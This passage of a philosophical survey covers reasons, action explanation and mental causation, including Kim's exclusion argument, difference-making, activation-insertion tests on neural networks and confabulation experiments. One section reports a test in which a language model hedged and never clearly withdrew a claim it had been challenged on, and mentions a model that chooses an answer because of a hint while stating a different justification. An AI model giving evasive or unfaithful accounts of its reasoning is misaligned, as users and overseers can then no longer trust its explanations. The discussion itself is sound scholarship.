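Cases where the agent is mistaken are harder for Dancy's account. If the man at the door was Ben's brother, Ana can't have left because Ben was there, since Ben wasn't there. In 2000, Dancy accepted that a falsehood can explain an action, so that someone might take an umbrella because it was raining even though it wasn't. Most philosophers found that unacceptable. In 2014, he said instead that Ana's leaving is explained by the fact that she left for the reason that Ben was there. That fact can hold even though Ben wasn't there, but it isn't her reason for leaving, and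 Dancy had wanted the reason that explains an action to be the reason that motivates it.

The new formula also doesn't meet Davidson's challenge, because it assumes that Ana left for one reason and not the other. A realist can accept most of what Dancy says about reasons and still think that a belief caused her to leave.

### What Ana would have done in other circumstances

The best non-causal answer to the challenge is to consider how Ana would have behaved if things had been different, which is how Sehon supports claims about goals. Suppose the hosts had offered her a sofa in the room where Ben was talking. If she would have lain down on it, she was leaving to rest. Suppose instead that Ben had gone home while she was looking for her coat. If she would then have hung the coat up again, she was leaving to avoid him. We wouldn't learn much from her response to the offer of a quiet bedroom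 where Ben wouldn't have found her, because the bedroom would have satisfied both wishes.

These tests can give the wrong answer. Suppose that if Ben had gone home, a friend would have reminded Ana about her early train, and she would have left anyway. Ben was still her reason for leaving. A teleologist can reply that we should imagine Ben going home and nobody mentioning the train. But we need some principle for deciding what else to hold fixed, and the obvious one, excluding any reason that wasn't already moving her, assumes the distinction we were trying to explain.

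Alfred Mele's case raises the opposite problem. Martians stop a man from acting and then move his body exactly as he was planning to move it. If they would also have followed his plans in other circumstances, his movements look as though he is directing them towards his goal, but he isn't doing anything. The teleologist might reply that his movements don't reliably serve his goals because the Martians could change their minds, but we can imagine Martians who never do.

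Wilson and Carl Ginet instead treat acting with an intention as basic. Mele objects that someone might have an intention that has no effect on what she does, so a causal connection is needed after all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies on their behalf that this misunderstands the view. They start with the person acting in order to achieve something, which they don't think has separate parts to connect, rather than with a mental state that has to be connected to a movement. The view is consistent, but it leaves Davidson's question unanswered, since on this view we can say only that Ana left for one purpose and not the other.

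Causalists, for their part, have no agreed account of deviant causal chains. In *Abweichende Kausalketten, abwegige Handlungsverläufe und die Rückkehr teleologischer Handlungserklärungen*, Löhrer (2006) weighs this problem against the teleologists' trouble with counterfactual situations and concludes that the two sides have reached a stalemate.

The stalemate is partly about the word "cause". Some causalists accept a weaker understanding of causal explanation, on which anyone who answers Davidson by saying what Ana would have done if Ben had gone home has given a causal explanation. Non-causalists can still deny that a separate inner state made her leave, but so can interpretivists and causalists who don't share Fodor's picture of the mind.

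### Stated reasons as commitments

Anscombe defined intentional action by a question that people ask each other. O'Brien, in *Actions and questions*, calls this approach strikingly social. Other philosophers have used similar ideas to explain what people are doing when they answer such a question.

Richard Moran points out that people often say what they think without examining their own minds. If someone asks Ana whether she believes it will rain, she looks at the sky. Her answer expresses a judgement about the weather rather than a discovery about her mind, and she is responsible for that judgement. Victoria McGeer adds that folk psychology regulates people as well as predicting them. Children learn to say what they want and believe, and to act in ways that fit what they have said.

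On this view, Ana takes on a commitment when she says she left the party because she was tired. Her friend can criticise the reason, perhaps by saying that she had slept until noon. If she stays out dancing until three the next night, the friend can ask her to explain herself. She may also try to live up to what she said by going home when she is tired. Her remark then shapes what she does later, even if tiredness was not why she left the first time.

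This is a good account of promises and statements of intention. If Ana says she is going home, and means it, but then goes to a bar, she has failed to carry out her intention, like the shopper with the margarine, but she hasn't misreported it. The account is less convincing for explanations of the past. Ana could stand by her claim that she left because she was tired, and live accordingly for years, and the claim would still be false if she left only because of Ben. The account also doesn't rule out causes. If she goes home early next time because of what she told her friend, her commitment seems to be one of the causes of her going.

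### Whether a language model owns its withdrawals

Muhammad, in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, applied a standard of this kind, taken from Robert Brandom, to a language model. Brandom describes conversation as a game in which players keep score of what each is committed to and entitled to claim. A speaker's commitments depend on what else she accepts. If she says a berry is red, she is committed to its being ripe if she thinks it is a raspberry, but unripe if she thinks it is a blackberry. When two of her claims conflict, she can lose her entitlement to one of them, and the other players can expect her to withdraw it.

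In November 2025, Muhammad asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. The model opposed a ban and favoured regulation, partly because adults should be free to choose and partly because AI companions can give lonely people "genuine comfort". Muhammad then challenged this answer in two ways:

- Muhammad asked the model to reconsider using words like "manipulative targeting" and "commodification of intimacy". It called these serious concerns, but said that governments regulate social media without banning it and kept its conclusion. It didn't explain why exploiting lonely people should call for regulation and not a ban.
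- Muhammad stipulated that long-term studies had found that AI companions increase social withdrawal and worsen mental health. The model agreed that this would conflict with what it had said about comfort and would make a ban easier to defend. But it never said that its earlier claim was false, and it didn't come out in favour of a ban.

Muhammad concludes that the model could describe how a reasonable speaker would change her mind but did not "cleanly own withdrawals". Its explanations are useful to people who give reasons, but it is not yet clear that the model gives reasons itself.

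Muhammad acknowledges that many people would do no better. They hedge, forget what they said and hold on to their conclusions. He answers that other people can remind a human speaker of what she said and hold her to it, so her failures are lapses within a practice that can correct them. With the model, the reader supplies most of the continuity between one answer and the next.

The test is weak evidence because it was a single conversation with one model, and Muhammad didn't give the same three prompts to any people. Muhammad also stipulated the studies instead of producing them, so it was reasonable for the model to say what would follow if they existed. The findings wouldn't have obliged it to support a ban either, because someone can accept that a product harms its users and still think adults should be free to use it.

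The wording of a withdrawal also matters less than what happens afterwards. A developer could train a model to say "I was wrong about that" whenever a user gives contrary evidence, and the model might still keep making the same claim. A better test would be to get a model to withdraw the claim about comfort and then, several questions later, ask it to write a leaflet for lonely people. Within one conversation, the withdrawal is part of the text the network processes, so it can affect the leaflet. In a new conversation, it has no effect unless the system has stored it or the user repeats it. Ana forgets things too, but when her friend reminds her, she can recognise the remark as her own and answer for it. Whatever the test shows, Muhammad is right that a hospital or court that relies on a model's explanation should make sure some person is answerable for the decision.

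Muhammad's test also concerns whether the model stands by its arguments, not whether they produced its answer. In the case of the misleading hint, a model might choose B because of the hint but fully own its stated justification, giving up B as soon as someone refuted it. Another model might correctly report that it had followed the hint but have no record of that report in the next conversation.

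## Whether physical mechanisms leave mental states anything to cause

Suppose Ana leaves a party because she wants to avoid Ben. Realists hold that this desire caused her to leave. But a physiologist could trace the movement of her legs back through her muscles and nerves to cells firing in her brain, and would find a sufficient physical cause at each step. If the desire isn't one of those causes, it seems to have played no part in her leaving. If it is, we still need to know whether its being about Ben made any difference.

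### Davidson's anomalous monism

In "Mental Events" (1970), Davidson argued that the desire is part of the physical sequence. He started from three principles:

- Some mental events cause physical events, as when a desire moves Ana's legs.
- When one event causes another, a strict law covers them. A strict law has no exceptions, although it may only fix probabilities.
- There are no strict laws for predicting or explaining mental events.

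The third principle is the most disputed. Davidson accepted it because he thought we ascribe beliefs and desires by a standard that physics doesn't use. We try to interpret people as reasonable, so we may change our minds about what Ana wants if our first interpretation would make nonsense of something else she did. A physicist measuring a stone's mass doesn't ask whether it would be reasonable for the stone to have that mass. Davidson concluded that mental and physical descriptions don't correspond closely enough for exceptionless laws to connect them.

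The principles seem to conflict, because the first two appear to require a strict law about desires and the third implies that no strict law can mention them. But Davidson had already argued in 1963 that the law behind an action need not mention desires. The law that covers Ana's desire and the movement of her legs must therefore describe the desire in physical terms, so her desire is a physical event. Davidson called this view anomalous monism because it holds that every event is physical (monism) and that the mental has no strict laws (anomalous).

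Critics objected that this leaves mental properties with no causal role. If a strict law connects events of a certain physical type with leg movements, Ana's desire moved her legs because it was an event of that type. The fact that it was a desire to avoid Ben seems to have contributed nothing, just as the meaning of the soprano's words contributes nothing to breaking the glass.

Ernest LePore and Barry Loewer answered that Ana wouldn't have left if the event hadn't been a desire to avoid Ben. We don't need a strict law to know this. A struck match lights only if it is dry and there is oxygen, yet we can be confident that a particular match wouldn't have lit if nobody had struck it. Critics replied that if the event hadn't been that desire, it would have had different physical properties too, and those would have kept Ana at the party. If we imagine the event with the same physical properties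 but without its content, she would still leave.

LePore and Loewer thought this test was too strict, because physical properties also fail it. If Ana had had the same desire but with different physical properties, she would still have left. Louise Antony objected that Davidson can't say this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she argued that if mental properties are anomalous, they don't constrain what an event would cause, so we can't say what Ana would have done.

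Davidson replied in 1993 that events don't cause things in virtue of their properties. He thought asking whether Ana's desire moved her as a mental or a physical event made no more sense than asking whether it moved her as described in English or in German. But his answer gives us no way to express the fact that pitch matters to the breaking of the glass and meaning doesn't.

### Kim's exclusion argument

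Jaegwon Kim posed a similar problem without relying on strict laws. His target was non-reductive physicalism, the view that mental properties depend entirely on physical properties but aren't identical to them. On this view, Ana's desire can't change unless something physical changes too. Philosophers express this by saying that the mental supervenes on the physical. In outline, Kim argued:

1. Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause.
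2. Mental properties are distinct from physical properties.
3. If an event has a sufficient cause, nothing distinct from that cause also causes it at the same time, unless the event is overdetermined.
4. Bodily movements are not systematically overdetermined.
5. So mental properties do not cause bodily movements.

An event is overdetermined if two independent processes are each enough to cause it. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem*, a house burns down because someone drops a lit match in the garbage just as lightning strikes.

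Philosophers defend the first premise by appealing to conservation laws and to the success of neuroscience in tracing behaviour to brain activity. Physicists have also never needed a distinctively mental cause to explain a physical event. The second premise rests mainly on multiple realization. The fourth premise is plausible because it would be an extraordinary coincidence if two independent processes led to the same movement every time anybody acted.

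The third premise is the most vulnerable. Non-reductive physicalists think that Ana's brain state guarantees her desire, whereas the match and the lightning are independent of each other. It isn't obvious why two causes should compete when one guarantees the other.

The argument also seems to prove too much. If it shows that desires cause nothing, it should show the same of storms, hearts, recessions and the high centre of gravity that topples a van, since these are multiply realizable too. Jerry Fodor and Lynne Rudder Baker took this as a sign that the argument is flawed. Kim replied that the question was how mental properties could be causes, not whether they are. His opponents can fairly say that an argument with these consequences has a false premise, but they still have to identify it.

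A few philosophers reject the first premise. Baker thought we should give it up if it conflicts with our established ways of explaining things. Others claim that some events in chemistry or physics lack sufficient physical causes. Most participants in the debate accept the premise and look for the mistake elsewhere.

### Identity, inheritance and separate effects

Identity theorists reject the second premise. If Ana's desire is her brain state, the two can't compete as causes. To deal with multiple realization, Kim and David Lewis divided mental kinds into narrower ones, so that pain in humans is one property and pain in octopuses is another. Desires would have to be divided further, because the desire to avoid Ben may be realized quite differently in two people. What we call the same desire would then be many properties that happen to share a name. According to Moore, in *Mental Causation,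 Autonomy and Action Theory*, even Kim worried that this kind of reduction looked like "a form of mental irrealism".

John Heil and David Robb tried to avoid this problem by distinguishing a general type from its particular instances. On their view, Ana's instance of wanting to avoid Ben is identical to an instance of a physical type, and that instance moves her legs. Other people's instances of the same mental type may be physically different. Critics ask whether Ana's instance moves her legs because it belongs to the mental type or the physical one.

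Other philosophers, including Sydney Shoemaker, reject the third premise because they think mental properties inherit causal powers from their realizers. Ana's brain state can do everything her desire can, such as make her leave, and more, such as produce a particular pattern on a scanner. The desire's powers are therefore part of the brain state's powers, and a whole doesn't exclude its parts from causing the same effect. When Gus steps on Lilian's toe, both Gus and his foot hurt her. This is a reasonable answer to Kim's question of what entitles a mental property to "a free ride" on a physical process, but it doesn't settle which of the brain state's many powers mattered when Ana left.

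Another reply accepts the third premise but denies that the two causes share an effect. Suppose a man hails a taxi. On this reply, the exact physical state of his brain explains the exact path of his arm, while his belief that a taxi is coming explains why the movement was an act of hailing. But once his brain has produced that movement in those circumstances, he has hailed a taxi, and his belief seems to have nothing left to cause.

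Lei Zhong and Tuomas Pernu made a bigger concession. They argued that mental states cause other mental states, but not the physical events that realize those states. Kim objected to this too. If Ana's present brain state guarantees her present desire, her earlier thoughts seem irrelevant to whether she has it. He named the objection after the theologian Jonathan Edwards, who believed that God creates the universe afresh at every moment. Moore thinks that basic principles about action give us reason to reject Kim's objection. Even if he is right, Zhong and Pernu's original position implies that Ana's desire doesn't move her legs, and realists wanted to defend the view that it does.

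### Program explanation

Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit accepted much of Kim's conclusion but denied that it makes mental states irrelevant. In one of their examples, water boils in a sealed flask and the glass cracks. Particular molecules struck the glass hard enough to crack it, but if they had missed, others would soon have done the same because the water was boiling. Jackson and Pettit said that the boiling "programs" for the crack, meaning that it ensures that something will crack the glass, although it doesn't strike the glass itself.

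Similarly, Ana's desire ensures that she is in one of the many brain states that would make her leave. The brain state causes her to leave, and the desire explains why some such state was present. This is useful even to someone who knows exactly which cells fired, because they might otherwise think that Ana left only because of an unlikely arrangement of cells.

Critics object that this is still epiphenomenalism, since the desire itself produces nothing. But the same distinction would apply to molecules, which have their effects because of smaller particles. If only properties at the lowest level of physics produce anything, then desires are no different in this respect from everything else above that level.

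### Proportional causes

Stephen Yablo's reply begins with a pigeon that is trained to peck only at red things and pecks at a crimson target. The target's being crimson was enough to make it peck, but it is misleading to say that it pecked because the target was crimson, since it would have pecked at a scarlet one too. Yablo held that a cause should be proportional to its effect, including what mattered and leaving out what didn't, so on his view the cause was the target's being red.

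List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, turned the idea into a test. In slightly simplified form:

> F makes the difference to G if (i) G occurs in every relevantly similar situation in which F is present, and (ii) G does not occur in any relevantly similar situation in which F is absent.

They illustrate it with a drug that cures patients at doses of 150 mg or more and doesn't help at lower doses. "At least 150 mg" meets both conditions. "More than 50 mg" fails the first because 100 mg cures nobody, and "exactly 150 mg" fails the second because 200 mg would also have worked.

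We can apply the test to Ana. Suppose that ten states of her brain, D1 to D10, realize a desire to avoid Ben, and ten others, N1 to N10, realize its absence. Any D state would make her leave when he arrives, and any N state would let her stay. On the night of the party she is in D3 and leaves.

Of the 190 possible pairs of these twenty states, 90 contain two states from the same group, and swapping one for the other never changes what Ana does. The other 100 contain states from different groups, and swapping them always changes what she does. Her desire therefore meets both conditions. D3 meets the first but not the second, because she would also have left in D4. So the desire made the difference to whether she left, even though D3 was sufficient to make her leave. If a cause is whatever makes the difference, Kim's third premise is false.

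Suppose instead that Ana wants to avoid Ben in all ten D states but leaves only in D3. Her desire then fails the first condition, while D3 meets both, so the realizer is the better cause. If all ten D states make her leave but only D3 makes her lead with her left foot, her desire is the better cause of her leaving, and D3 is the better cause of her leading with that foot.

List and Menzies call a causal relation realization-insensitive if the effect would still have occurred with a slightly different realizer. They show that when a mental state makes the difference in this way, its realizer doesn't. In other cases both can make the difference, depending on which alternatives count as relevantly similar. Suppose D3 would have realized Ana's desire in every situation similar enough to count, and the smallest change that replaced D3 would have made her stay. Then the desire and D3 both make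 a difference to what she does. So no general principle settles which level contains the cause, and we have to investigate each case.

The example assumes that we can group the states without looking at what they make Ana do. If we group D1 to D10 only because they all make her leave, it is trivial that the group makes her leave. We need other grounds for calling them a desire to avoid Ben. For example, his rudeness produced them, and they also make her feel relieved when he cancels a dinner.

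Experiments on monkeys provide a real case with something like this structure. Richard Andersen's group at Caltech recorded the activity of cells in a brain region that encodes plans to reach for things. A computer program used the cells' average firing rates to predict which of eight targets a monkey would reach for, with 67.5% accuracy, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. Many different sequences of firing have the same average rate, so the intention has many realizers. But the researchers only recorded the firing. To show that the differences among realizers didn't matter, they would have had to alter the timing of the firing while keeping the average rate the same.

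### Objections to difference-making

Kim had in mind a stronger relation than difference-making, in which a cause produces its effect. List and Menzies reply that nobody has explained this relation clearly, and that being sufficient for an effect isn't enough to cause it. Taking a contraceptive pill is sufficient for a man not to get pregnant, but it isn't why he doesn't.

Kim could say that production requires a continuous physical process, such as a transfer of energy, which the pill example lacks. But many ordinary causes lack one too. Jonathan Schaffer pointed out that a nerve signal makes a muscle contract by removing something that was blocking the contraction, while the energy comes from the muscle itself. If causes had to transfer energy to their effects, neither Ana's desire nor the firing of her nerve cells would have caused her legs to move, so Kim's realizers would have no advantage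 over mental states as causes.

Russo (2013), in *A Defense of Nonreductive Mental Causation*, objects instead that proportionality is too demanding, because applying it consistently would force us to abandon most of our ordinary causal judgments. A nurse who gave a patient exactly 150 mg of the drug would be surprised to hear that this dose didn't cause the patient's recovery. The objection seems right about the word "cause". It is more natural to say that the dose cured him and that what mattered was that it was at least 150 mg. We can likewise accept that D3 caused Ana to leave, while saying that it did so because it realized a desire to avoid Ben. This is close to what realists mean when they say that desires cause behaviour in virtue of their content.

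It does not favour Fodor's form of realism in particular. The ten D states might have no part in common that works like an inner sentence. An interpretivist could group them by how Ana is disposed to behave in them, and that pattern could still make the difference to whether she leaves.

### Whether anyone can intervene on a desire

Under Woodward's interventionist theory, which he set out in a 2003 book, one variable causes another if some intervention on the first would change the second while other relevant variables stay fixed. An intervention must take control of the first variable and affect the second only through the first. For example, a doctor who tests a drug by giving it only to patients who also exercise more has not intervened on the drug alone, since the exercise might be what helps them.

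Several philosophers thought that this theory would protect mental causation from Kim's argument. In *Interventionist Causal Exclusion and Non-reductive Physicalism*, Baumgartner argued that it does the opposite. To intervene on Ana's desire, we would have to change it while holding her brain state fixed, because her brain state also affects whether she leaves. But her desire supervenes on her brain state, so it can't change unless the brain state does. The intervention is therefore impossible, so on Woodward's original definitions her desire doesn't cause her to leave.

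The argument needs weaker premises than Kim's. It requires only that the realizer is a cause of the movement, not that physical causes are sufficient or that overdetermination is rare. It also applies to what looks like ordinary evidence for mental causes. In one of Baumgartner's examples, a man reaches for the phone to call his investment banker because he believes he can make a large profit. If someone tells him about a financial crisis, he relaxes his arm. But the news changes his brain as well as his belief, so his response may not show that the belief was moving his arm.

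In 2008, Woodward suggested that a causal claim has no clear meaning if the interventions needed to test it are impossible. That would block Baumgartner's conclusion that desires cause nothing. But Baumgartner pointed out that it would also make the claim that desires do cause things meaningless, and non-reductive physicalists think that claim is both meaningful and true.

Woodward (2011) gave a better answer in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, arguing that exclusion arguments hold the wrong things fixed. Experimenters control for a second factor when it might vary separately and mislead them, as exercise might in the drug trial, but a realizer can't vary in that way. Similarly, testing whether warming a room will melt chocolate doesn't require warming the room while keeping the motion of its molecules fixed. On the revised theory, an intervention on Ana's desire may change its realizer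 too, provided that the intervention doesn't separately affect whether she leaves, for example by frightening her.

Other philosophers would rather change the assumption about supervenience. Gebharter and Sekatskaya (2024) propose a weaker, probabilistic connection between mental states and their physical bases. But most physicalists want to keep the strict connection because it is a large part of physicalism.

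In *Rendering Interventionism and Non-Reductive Physicalism Compatible*, Baumgartner accepts that revised theories like Woodward's no longer rule out mental causation, but asks whether they provide any evidence for it. If every intervention on Ana's desire also changes her brain state, her staying might be due to the change in her brain state alone. Swapping realizers within a group helps, because it changes her brain state without changing her desire. If she leaves in all ten D states and stays in all ten N states, we have good evidence that what mattered about her brain state was whether it realized the desire. We have no evidence that the desire added anything to her brain state's effect on her legs, but a non-reductive physicalist needn't believe that it did.

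### Content and the coin in the vending machine

Even if Ana's desire made the difference, there is a separate reason to doubt whether its being about Ben mattered. What a thought is about seems to depend partly on things outside the thinker's head. Ana's desire is about Ben because he is the man she has met. If she had grown up in a different city and met an exact double of Ben there, her brain might have been just the same, but her desire would have been about the double.

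Dretske compared thoughts to coins in a vending machine. A coin is a quarter only if it comes from a United States mint, but the machine responds to its size, weight and other physical features. It would respond the same way to a good counterfeit. Similarly, Ana's nerve cells respond to the signals they receive from other cells, not to the history that makes those signals about Ben. Identifying her desire with a brain state doesn't solve this problem, because the history isn't in her brain.

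One response is that each content corresponds to an internal property, such as the shape of one of Fodor's inner symbols, and that this property causes behaviour. This explains how Ana's behaviour can fit what she thinks, but it also suggests that we could leave content out of the explanation, as Stich recommended in 1983.

Dretske answered by distinguishing two questions about causes. One is why the machine released a can at noon. It did so because somebody put in a disc of the right size and weight. The other is why the machine releases cans when it receives such discs. It does so because its builders knew that these discs are nearly always quarters. So the fact that the discs are money helps to explain why the machine works as it does, although the machine can't detect that they are money. Dretske called the first kind of cause a triggering cause and the second a structuring cause.

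He thought that learning does in animals what the builders do for the machine. Suppose a bird eats a monarch butterfly, gets sick, and afterwards avoids butterflies that look like monarchs. Seeing a monarch produces a state in the bird's brain that now makes the bird turn away. The state came to have this effect because it indicated that a monarch was there. If it had indicated something harmless, learning would not have connected it to turning away. What the state indicates is therefore a structuring cause of the bird's behaviour.

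This account explains well how content can matter without interfering in the physical process, but it makes content matter in the past. Content explains why the bird has the connection, while the present state would make the bird turn away whatever its history had been. Dretske accepted a strange consequence of this. If lightning happened to create an exact physical duplicate of Ana, the duplicate would walk out when Ben arrived, but she would have no beliefs or desires to explain it because she would have no history of learning.

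New thoughts are also a problem for Dretske's account. Ana may never before have believed that Ben was at this party, so learning can't have connected that belief with leaving. Dretske's defenders can say that she learned to recognise Ben and parties separately, but they then have to explain how the contents of a belief's parts determine the effects of the whole belief.

Another reply is that reasons usually explain actions, such as avoiding somebody, rather than bodily movements. If Ana's brain were the same but her desire were about Ben's double, her legs would move in the same way, but she would be walking away from a different man. Her history with Ben makes no difference to how her legs move on this occasion, but it does make a difference to whether she is avoiding Ben. The content of a desire can therefore be relevant to explaining an action even if it isn't relevant to explaining the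 movement of a muscle.

### Testing a network by insertion

Neural networks make some of these questions easier to test, because researchers can record and change their activations. The exclusion argument applies to networks too. The voltages in a computer's chips are sufficient for each output, and different chips can compute the same activations. Anyone who says that a network's activations cause its output is therefore citing a multiply realizable cause.

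*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that biologists describe mechanisms at many levels, such as cells and organs, and don't have to treat the lowest level as the most real. We can likewise describe a neural network by its individual activations or by the steps of a calculation. Causal abstraction, a framework developed by Atticus Geiger and colleagues, lets researchers test whether a higher-level description matches the causes at the lower level.

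Suppose that a network has learned to add three single-digit numbers. We suspect that it adds the first two and then adds the third to the result, and that a certain group of its activations carries the first sum. Given 2 + 3 + 4, the network outputs 9. To test the hypothesis, we:

1. run the network on another problem, 5 + 1 + 8, and record the activations in that group, which should carry a first sum of 6;
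2. run it on 2 + 3 + 4 again, but replace the activations in that group with the recorded ones;
3. let the network finish and read its output.

If the hypothesis is correct, the network should now output 6 + 4 = 10, although 10 is not the answer to either problem. Other hypotheses predict different outputs:

| What the group of activations carries | Output after the insertion |
|---|---|
| The first sum | 6 + 4 = 10 |
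| Only the first number | 5 + 3 + 4 = 12 |
| Only the second number | 2 + 1 + 4 = 7 |
| The total | 14 |
| Nothing that affects the output | 9 |

We could take the activations from 5 + 1 + *c* for any *c* and still expect 10, since the third number in that problem shouldn't matter. We should also try insertions that leave the first sum unchanged. The activations for 1 + 4 may differ from those for 2 + 3, but if we insert them into 2 + 3 + 4, the output should stay at 9. The two sets of activations are different realizers of the same sum, like the ten brain states that realize Ana's desire.

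There are 1,000 problems of this kind, so there are 1,000,000 ways to choose one problem to run and one to take the activations from. The hypothesis predicts an output for each choice, and the share of correct predictions measures how well it describes the network. If 80% of the predictions are correct, the description is only approximate.

Baumgartner's objection doesn't apply to this test, because we never try to change the first sum while holding fixed the activations that realize it. We change the sum by changing those activations, and we hold fixed the earlier activations that carry the third number.

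If the network passes, we have strong evidence that it contains a state that affects the output as a first sum should, and that the other differences between the states we swapped don't matter. This may not be the only correct description of the network, which might also calculate the second sum, 3 + 4, somewhere else and use both. Williams and colleagues argue that we should judge a way of dividing a network into parts by how well it supports prediction, explanation and intervention, rather than look for a single true division.

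A network can also pass the test without working as the description suggests, if researchers may search through its activations and combine them in any way they like. Testing on problems not used in the search gives some protection against this, as does limiting how complicated the combination can be. A failure is ambiguous too, because the sum may be elsewhere in the network.

Passing the insertion test also doesn't show that the state is about numbers in the sense that interests philosophers. Williams and colleagues distinguish the vehicle of a representation, which is the internal state that has the effects, from its content, which is what the state represents. In the insertion test, we change the vehicle and check that its effects fit the content we have assigned to it. The same network would pass in the same way if we used it to count apples. A theory like Dretske's might add that the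 state represents a sum because it carries information about the sum and training gave it its effects for that reason. But a state that carries a sum isn't a belief, because a belief would also have to combine with desires and guide different kinds of behaviour. Interventions on language models raise the same issues, and the variables are much less tidy.

### What would settle the question

We can't settle by experiment whether causes must produce their effects in Kim's sense or only make a difference to them, so we have to judge each view by what it implies about cases where we already have firm opinions. Difference-making does better on these cases because it allows storms and nerve signals to be causes. We also need difference-making for Davidson's original problem, since we want to know which of Ana's two desires made the difference to her leaving.

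If we understand causes in this way, whether her desire to avoid Ben caused her to leave is an empirical question. To test it, scientists would have to remove the desire while leaving her tiredness alone. They would also have to identify a range of brain states in which she has the desire, using evidence other than whether she leaves, and replace her actual state with others from that range. If she nearly always left when she had the desire and nearly always stayed when it was removed, the desire would be the cause. If the result depended on which of these states she was in, it would be wrong to cite the desire as the cause, even though she had it. And if some classification of her brain states that cut across our ideas of belief and desire consistently predicted her behaviour better, that would support Churchland's view that neuroscience will replace folk psychology.

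## Whether people's stated reasons report what moved them

Psychologists can test people's stated reasons by varying one feature of a situation across a large group, seeing whether it changes what people do, and then asking them why they did it. If the feature affected the group's behaviour and nobody mentions it, the stated reasons are at best incomplete. This test is cruder than removing Ana's desire to avoid Ben while leaving her tiredness in place, which nobody can do.

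### Identical stockings

In the best-known experiment in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a shop and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when asked for reasons, and when the interviewer suggested it might have had an effect, virtually everyone denied it, often with a worried glance.

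People also cited things that had made no difference. In another experiment, 152 students read a scene from a novel in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some read a version without a description of the baby's messy crib. They found the scene just as moving as the others did, but 86% of those who had read the description said it had added to the scene's effect.

Nisbett and Wilson thought that people answer such questions by judging what would plausibly cause a choice like theirs, not by remembering what did cause it. An experiment by Nisbett and Bellows tested this idea. Women read a job applicant's file, in which the researchers varied five things, such as whether she had an excellent academic record and whether she had spilled coffee at her interview. The women judged the applicant in four ways and said how much each fact had influenced each judgement. Other people,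 who had not read the file, guessed how such facts would influence a reader. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means none:

| Judgement of the applicant | Readers' reports and the actual effects | Readers' reports and outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

The readers described the influences on their judgements of intelligence very accurately, but so did the outsiders, whose guesses correlated at 0.98 with the actual effects. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that an accurate report is evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess. By this standard, Ana's explanation would have to be more accurate than the guess of a stranger who knew only that a tired woman had left a party soon after a man she disliked came in.

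### Objections to Nisbett and Wilson

Nisbett and Wilson admitted that the shoppers might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. They had also chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so we can't infer from their results how often people misreport their reasons in everyday life. But they added that their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports.

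Critics objected that several of the experiments used inappropriate statistical tests, and argued that a reanalysis of the Bellows study showed that readers had some access to their own thinking. Each correlation in the table compares only five pairs of averages, one for each fact about the applicant. With so few points, a correlation can easily be near zero by chance. Averages also can't show whether the readers who minded the spilled coffee most were the ones who said so.

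Another of the experiments has a similar problem. Students memorised pairs of words, including "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. On average, memorising such pairs doubled the frequency of the expected answer, here "Tide", from 10% to 20%. Students explained their answers by saying things like "My mother uses Tide", and almost none mentioned the word pairs. But about half of those who gave the expected answer would presumably have given it anyway, and for some of them the explanation may have been true, though we can't tell from the experiment which ones.

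*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical readings of the stocking experiment misidentify what introspection is supposed to reveal. Suppose a shopper examined the stockings from left to right, and the last pair seemed the sheerest because she saw it last. She chose it because it seemed the sheerest, and would have chosen a different pair if that pair had seemed sheerer. Her stated reason is then her motivating reason, although she is wrong about the stockings and doesn't know why the last pair seemed the sheerest. Similarly, Othello can truthfully say that he acted because, as he saw it, Desdemona was unfaithful, without knowing what made him believe it.

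But she might have reached for the pair on the right and only afterwards found something to admire in it. She would then give the same explanation, but it would be false. Nisbett and Wilson could have investigated this by asking some shoppers to rate the sheerness of each pair before choosing.

### Split-brain patients

Stronger evidence of confabulation comes from patients whose surgeons had cut the corpus callosum, the main bundle of nerve fibres between the brain's two hemispheres, to control severe epilepsy. In most people, the left hemisphere produces speech. Each hemisphere receives what the eyes see on the opposite side of the point they are looking at. Michael Gazzaniga could therefore flash a word to the left of that point in these patients' view without the speaking hemisphere receiving it.

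One of Gazzaniga's patients, P.S., could read with either hemisphere. *A little history goes a long way* reports that P.S. stood up when the team showed the command "stand up" to his right hemisphere. When the experimenter asked why, he answered, "Oh, I needed to stretch." In a more famous test, his left hemisphere saw a chicken's claw and his right hemisphere saw a snowy scene. Asked to choose matching pictures, P.S. pointed to a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. He explained the shovel by saying that you need one to clean out the chicken shed.

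In these cases we know what led to the action, and we know the speaking hemisphere had no information about that cause. But the cases involve only a few people, and epilepsy and surgery had both changed their brains. *Reason and less* warns that ordinary mistakes about reasons may differ from split-brain confabulation more than they resemble it. In one of its examples, someone choosing between two similar job candidates picks the more attractive one and cites that candidate's qualifications. The person choosing has at least considered the qualifications, so the explanation omits the influence of attractiveness but isn't necessarily made up.

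The split-brain cases cast much more doubt on the patient's testimony than on intentional explanation. He stood up because the screen displayed an instruction to stand. If it had displayed an instruction to wave, he would presumably have waved, so the content of what his right hemisphere read seems to have mattered. The cases are awkward for an interpretivist who wants a single set of beliefs and desires for each person. When researchers asked P.S. what job he wanted, he said "draftsman" aloud, but his left hand spelled out "race car driver" in Scrabble letters.

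### Explaining a choice one didn't make

Nisbett and Wilson's paper became famous, but Johansson, Hall and colleagues complained in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006) that no research programme had continued its experiments. *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005) had already described their method for catching individuals giving false reasons. They showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women and asked which woman in each pair was more attractive. For some pairs, the experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons, but three times per participant he used a card trick to hand over the other one.

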